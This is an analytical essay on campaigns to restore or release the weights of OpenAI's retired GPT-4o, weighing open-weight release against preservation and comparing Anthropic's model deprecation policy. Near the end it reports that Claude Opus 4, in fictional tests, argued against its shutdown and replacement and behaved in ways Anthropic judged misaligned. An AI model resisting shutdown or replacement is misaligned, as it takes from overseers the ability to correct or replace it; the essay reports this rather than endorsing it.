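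Microsoft has limited further training to customers who were already fine-tuning by 31 March 2026. Such a customer could in principle train a copy on a few bland examples and keep a model very close to the August snapshot for another year. This doesn't help most people who miss GPT-4o, because they would have had to become Azure customers within seven weeks of the ChatGPT retirement, and the August snapshot is older than the model they remember.

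### How the campaign's demands changed

The largest petition, *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT*, asks OpenAI to keep the model in ChatGPT and the API. It had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). After the rush of signatures around the retirement, it had gained only about nine a day.

Calls to release the weights have attracted far fewer people, and were rare even among the campaign posts that Wu collected. Jacqui Damore started the larger of two petitions for open weights, *Open Source GPT-4o* (2025), two weeks after the first removal. Damore counted 1,234 signatures the day after the ChatGPT retirement (*Open Source GPT-4o Petition*, 2026), and the total was 1,966 by May.

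Damore argues that GPT-4o was assistive technology for neurodivergent people and others in distress, and that removing it without offering an equivalent may be discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The petition includes instructions for complaining to the US Department of Justice. The legal argument looks weak. One of the two provisions it relies on, Section 508, governs technology that federal agencies buy and use, so it does not bind OpenAI as a seller to the public. The other requires businesses to serve disabled customers on equal terms, which is a much weaker requirement than keeping a particular product on sale.

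The petition also contains a claim that "69% of relational memory was erased". Damore bases this on the size of one personal data export, which shrank from 1.76 GB to 545.9 MB in two weeks. An export can shrink for many reasons, including a change in how it handles images, so the figure is no evidence that ChatGPT lost any stored memory.

The second petition, *Save GPT-4o*, dates from 1 February 2026. Its organisers want OpenAI to publish the weights and architecture under a licence for non-commercial research, keep the older models affordable for individuals, and provide a "Legacy Interface" for people who cannot code. The petition had 463 signatures in May and 472 in October.

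On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought placards and several hundred paper cranes, and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life.

In late July, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to release the weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell what it covers. It specified the March 2025 version, a sensible choice for people who wanted the GPT-4o they had known, since no API snapshot contains that version. As a fallback, the coalition asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete the model, even if it had not yet decided whether to release it.

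The latest proposal came on 7 October from a long-standing campaigner who posts on X as BlueBeba. BlueBeba asks OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and to release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. The request excludes the training data, internal tools and post-training methods, which BlueBeba compares to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. BlueBeba also complains that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o as outdated while treating it as too valuable ever to release.

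量子位 reported on 11 October that OpenAI had not responded to any of these requests. Three days later the company announced the end of the last snapshots. It has made no known public reply about the weights since.

量子位 describes the campaigners as asking for less and less, from giving the model back, to releasing its weights, to merely not deleting it. The last demand is smaller than the others, but it is doubtful that releasing the weights is a smaller demand than giving the model back. Releasing weights is permanent, whereas OpenAI can add a model to a menu and later remove it, as it did with GPT-4o.

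### The case for release

The best argument for releasing the weights is that it would put little burden on OpenAI. The reasons the company gave for retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT do not apply to a file that other people store and run. OpenAI would have to do some work to prepare the release, since it built GPT-4o for its own systems and outsiders would need code to run it, but this would be a single project, not a permanent service.

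OpenAI also has no general objection to publishing weights. On 5 August 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it released two open-weight gpt-oss models under the same Apache 2.0 licence that the coalition wants (Digital Watch's *OpenAI moves to challenge Meta and China with open-weight models*). In July 2026 it signed an industry letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). Damore also points to a rival, Elon Musk's xAI, which published the weights of its chatbot models Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2.5 in August 2025.

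These precedents show that a company can release a model's weights, but they are weaker as a reason for OpenAI to release GPT-4o's. Goldman (2025) observed in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI created gpt-oss for release while keeping its most valuable intellectual property closed. OpenAI built GPT-4o, by contrast, as a product that it would always control.

The coalition bases its safety argument on GPT-4o's system card, the safety report that OpenAI published in August 2024. It concludes that the weights are safe to publish because OpenAI rated the model low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. It left out the only rating that counted against its argument, which was medium risk for persuasion. That made the model's overall rating medium, because OpenAI used the highest of the four. The medium rating does not prove that the model is dangerous,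 since the text model had only just crossed the threshold and OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy medium-risk models.

More seriously, the card describes an earlier version of the model. OpenAI published the card seven months before March 2025 and retrained the model several times in between. Altman had called the late-March version, among others, too sycophantic, and none of the card's four ratings covers sycophancy or emotional dependence, the subjects of the lawsuits.

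The coalition is probably right about dangerous capabilities, though, and it could make the case without the card, because far stronger open-weight models are already available. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and reviewers put it on a par with leading American models. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that the open approach risked making AI "ungovernable", but added that he might be fine with open weights at Kimi K3's level of risk. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and it probably couldn't help a hacker with anything that Kimi K3 wouldn't do better.

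### The objections

OpenAI has not explained why it keeps the weights closed, so the following objections are ones it could make.

The first objection is that the weights would expose trade secrets. BlueBeba's comparison with a dish understates this risk, because engineers can learn a lot from a finished model. The weights would reveal GPT-4o's size and structure, which OpenAI has never published, and competitors could study how it joined text, images and sound in one network. ChatGPT's voice and image features may also have kept using some of the design. The objection was strong in 2024, but these secrets lose value every year, and by 2026 competitors were giving away better text models.

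The loss of safeguards is more serious. Much of OpenAI's protection for GPT-4o users in ChatGPT, including routing emotional conversations and trying to identify teenagers, happened outside the model and would not come with the weights. API customers also used GPT-4o without ChatGPT's router, but OpenAI could still cut off a customer who misused it. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission to the European Commission by the think tank CFG, warns that people can strip the built-in safety training from open-weight models with minimal effort, and that thousands of such stripped versions already circulate. The organisers of *Save GPT-4o* ask for "appropriate safety measures", but OpenAI could not use a licence to enforce these against someone who downloads the file anonymously.

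Campaigners say that no other model is like GPT-4o, which makes it harder for them to reply that lonely or delusional people can already download other chatbots without safeguards, so one more would make little difference. If GPT-4o affects people as no other model does, releasing it would add a risk that other models do not. Campaigners could consistently argue that it is uniquely helpful and no more harmful than the rest, but this is difficult to defend given the tests in which it reinforced delusions more than GPT-5 did.

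The third objection is liability. If OpenAI published the March version now and someone died after using it, the family's lawyers could cite the existing lawsuits as proof that the company had been warned. The Apache licence disclaims responsibility for damage, but a bereaved parent who never accepted the licence could argue that it does not bind them. Publication would also let any expert witness test the model freely, which OpenAI's lawyers would presumably dislike but which might benefit everyone else.

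All three stem from the fact that releasing the weights would be irreversible, unlike the April update and the first removal, which OpenAI undid within days. A company that is unsure whether a model is harmful therefore has good reason to wait before releasing its weights.

Releasing the weights might also disappoint the people who want it most. Damore hopes that communities could run GPT-4o locally with "no gatekeepers". The petition's estimate that the model has 200–500 billion parameters is a guess. At that size, and compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would need 100–250 GB of memory. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 GB, so most users would have to rent the model from a hosting company, which could raise prices or close. They would also lose ChatGPT's system prompt and memory, which shaped the GPT-4o they knew but are not part of its weights.

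### Keeping the weights without releasing them

A promise not to delete GPT-4o avoids nearly all of these objections. Nobody outside OpenAI would see the weights, no safeguards would be lost, and the company could still decide against release later. Storing the weights would also be cheap. Even at the top of Damore's estimate, with two bytes per parameter, they would take up 1,000 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. OpenAI would have to guard the file against theft, but it already does this for its other models.

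OpenAI has not said that it plans to delete anything, and its offer of dedicated capacity after a shutdown suggests that it keeps at least some retired models. The lawsuits make deletion even less likely for now, because parties to a case generally have to preserve relevant evidence, and the versions of GPT-4o that the plaintiffs used are highly relevant. A public promise not to delete the weights would still apply after the cases and that duty end, and OpenAI has less excuse for ignoring this request than any of the campaign's others.

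Such a promise would not give users a model to talk to. It would mainly help researchers, and only if OpenAI gave them access. Keeman and Keeman's comparison of empathy and Ibrahim and colleagues' work on warmth both used the August 2024 snapshot. After 14 January, nobody outside OpenAI and a few Azure customers will be able to check their results on the same model. OpenAI could solve this by giving approved researchers supervised access, ideally including the versions from spring 2025 that never had a snapshot. That would help to settle how dangerous GPT-4o was without re-releasing it, but none of the petitions makes such access a central demand.

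### What Anthropic promises

Campaigners often cite Anthropic as the company that does this properly. *Save GPT-4o* wrongly states that Anthropic recognised that users form "morally relevant bonds" with models. In its November 2025 policy, Anthropic used "morally relevant" only about preferences or experiences that the models themselves might have, a possibility it called the most speculative of its concerns.

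Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models and of future models that it uses heavily inside the company. It will also interview each model before retirement about its development and use, record any preferences about future models, and store the answers with the weights. It has not promised to act on those preferences. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement, but requested a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

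Anthropic also hopes that making retirement less final will give models less reason to resist replacement, a motive with no counterpart in the GPT-4o campaign. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and replaced, and when testers left it no other option, it behaved in ways that Anthropic considered misaligned. The interviews may look eccentric, and Anthropic admits that the answers depend heavily on how the interviewer frames the questions. But keeping the weights makes sense for users and researchers whether or not the models have any welfare to protect.

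Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process, and Anthropic kept it available to paying users after retiring it. In its interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and agreed to post its weekly essays for at least three months, reviewing but not editing them first.

This shows that a company can formally retire a model and still let devoted customers use it. OpenAI could have done the same with GPT-4o, but its officials reportedly wanted people to stop talking to the model. Anthropic, by contrast, considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model at the time of its release and was happy for people to keep talking to it.

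Opus 3 is also an exception within Anthropic. The company retired seven more models from its API between February and November 2026, and its general rule is that requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic guarantees at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*, a third of OpenAI's stated minimum. It announced the end of Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026, exactly 60 days before the shutdown, which was less notice than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o's last snapshots.

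Anthropic's policy preserves model weights but does not guarantee access to the models. The company hopes to make its past models public again "at some point" but has not given a date. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi calls the policy an excellent first step beyond anything at other AI companies, but says that much remains to be done to preserve some form of access. The policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic has not said who would keep the weights if the company failed, or how outsiders could check that it still has them.

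Anthropic's policy would also leave a gap if OpenAI copied it word for word, because OpenAI released many versions of GPT-4o under one name. Anthropic promises to keep each released model, which is clear enough when each model has a fixed, dated version. Under the same wording, OpenAI could store only the November 2024 snapshot and claim to have preserved GPT-4o. The people who signed the petitions would want a promise that covers the 2025 versions.
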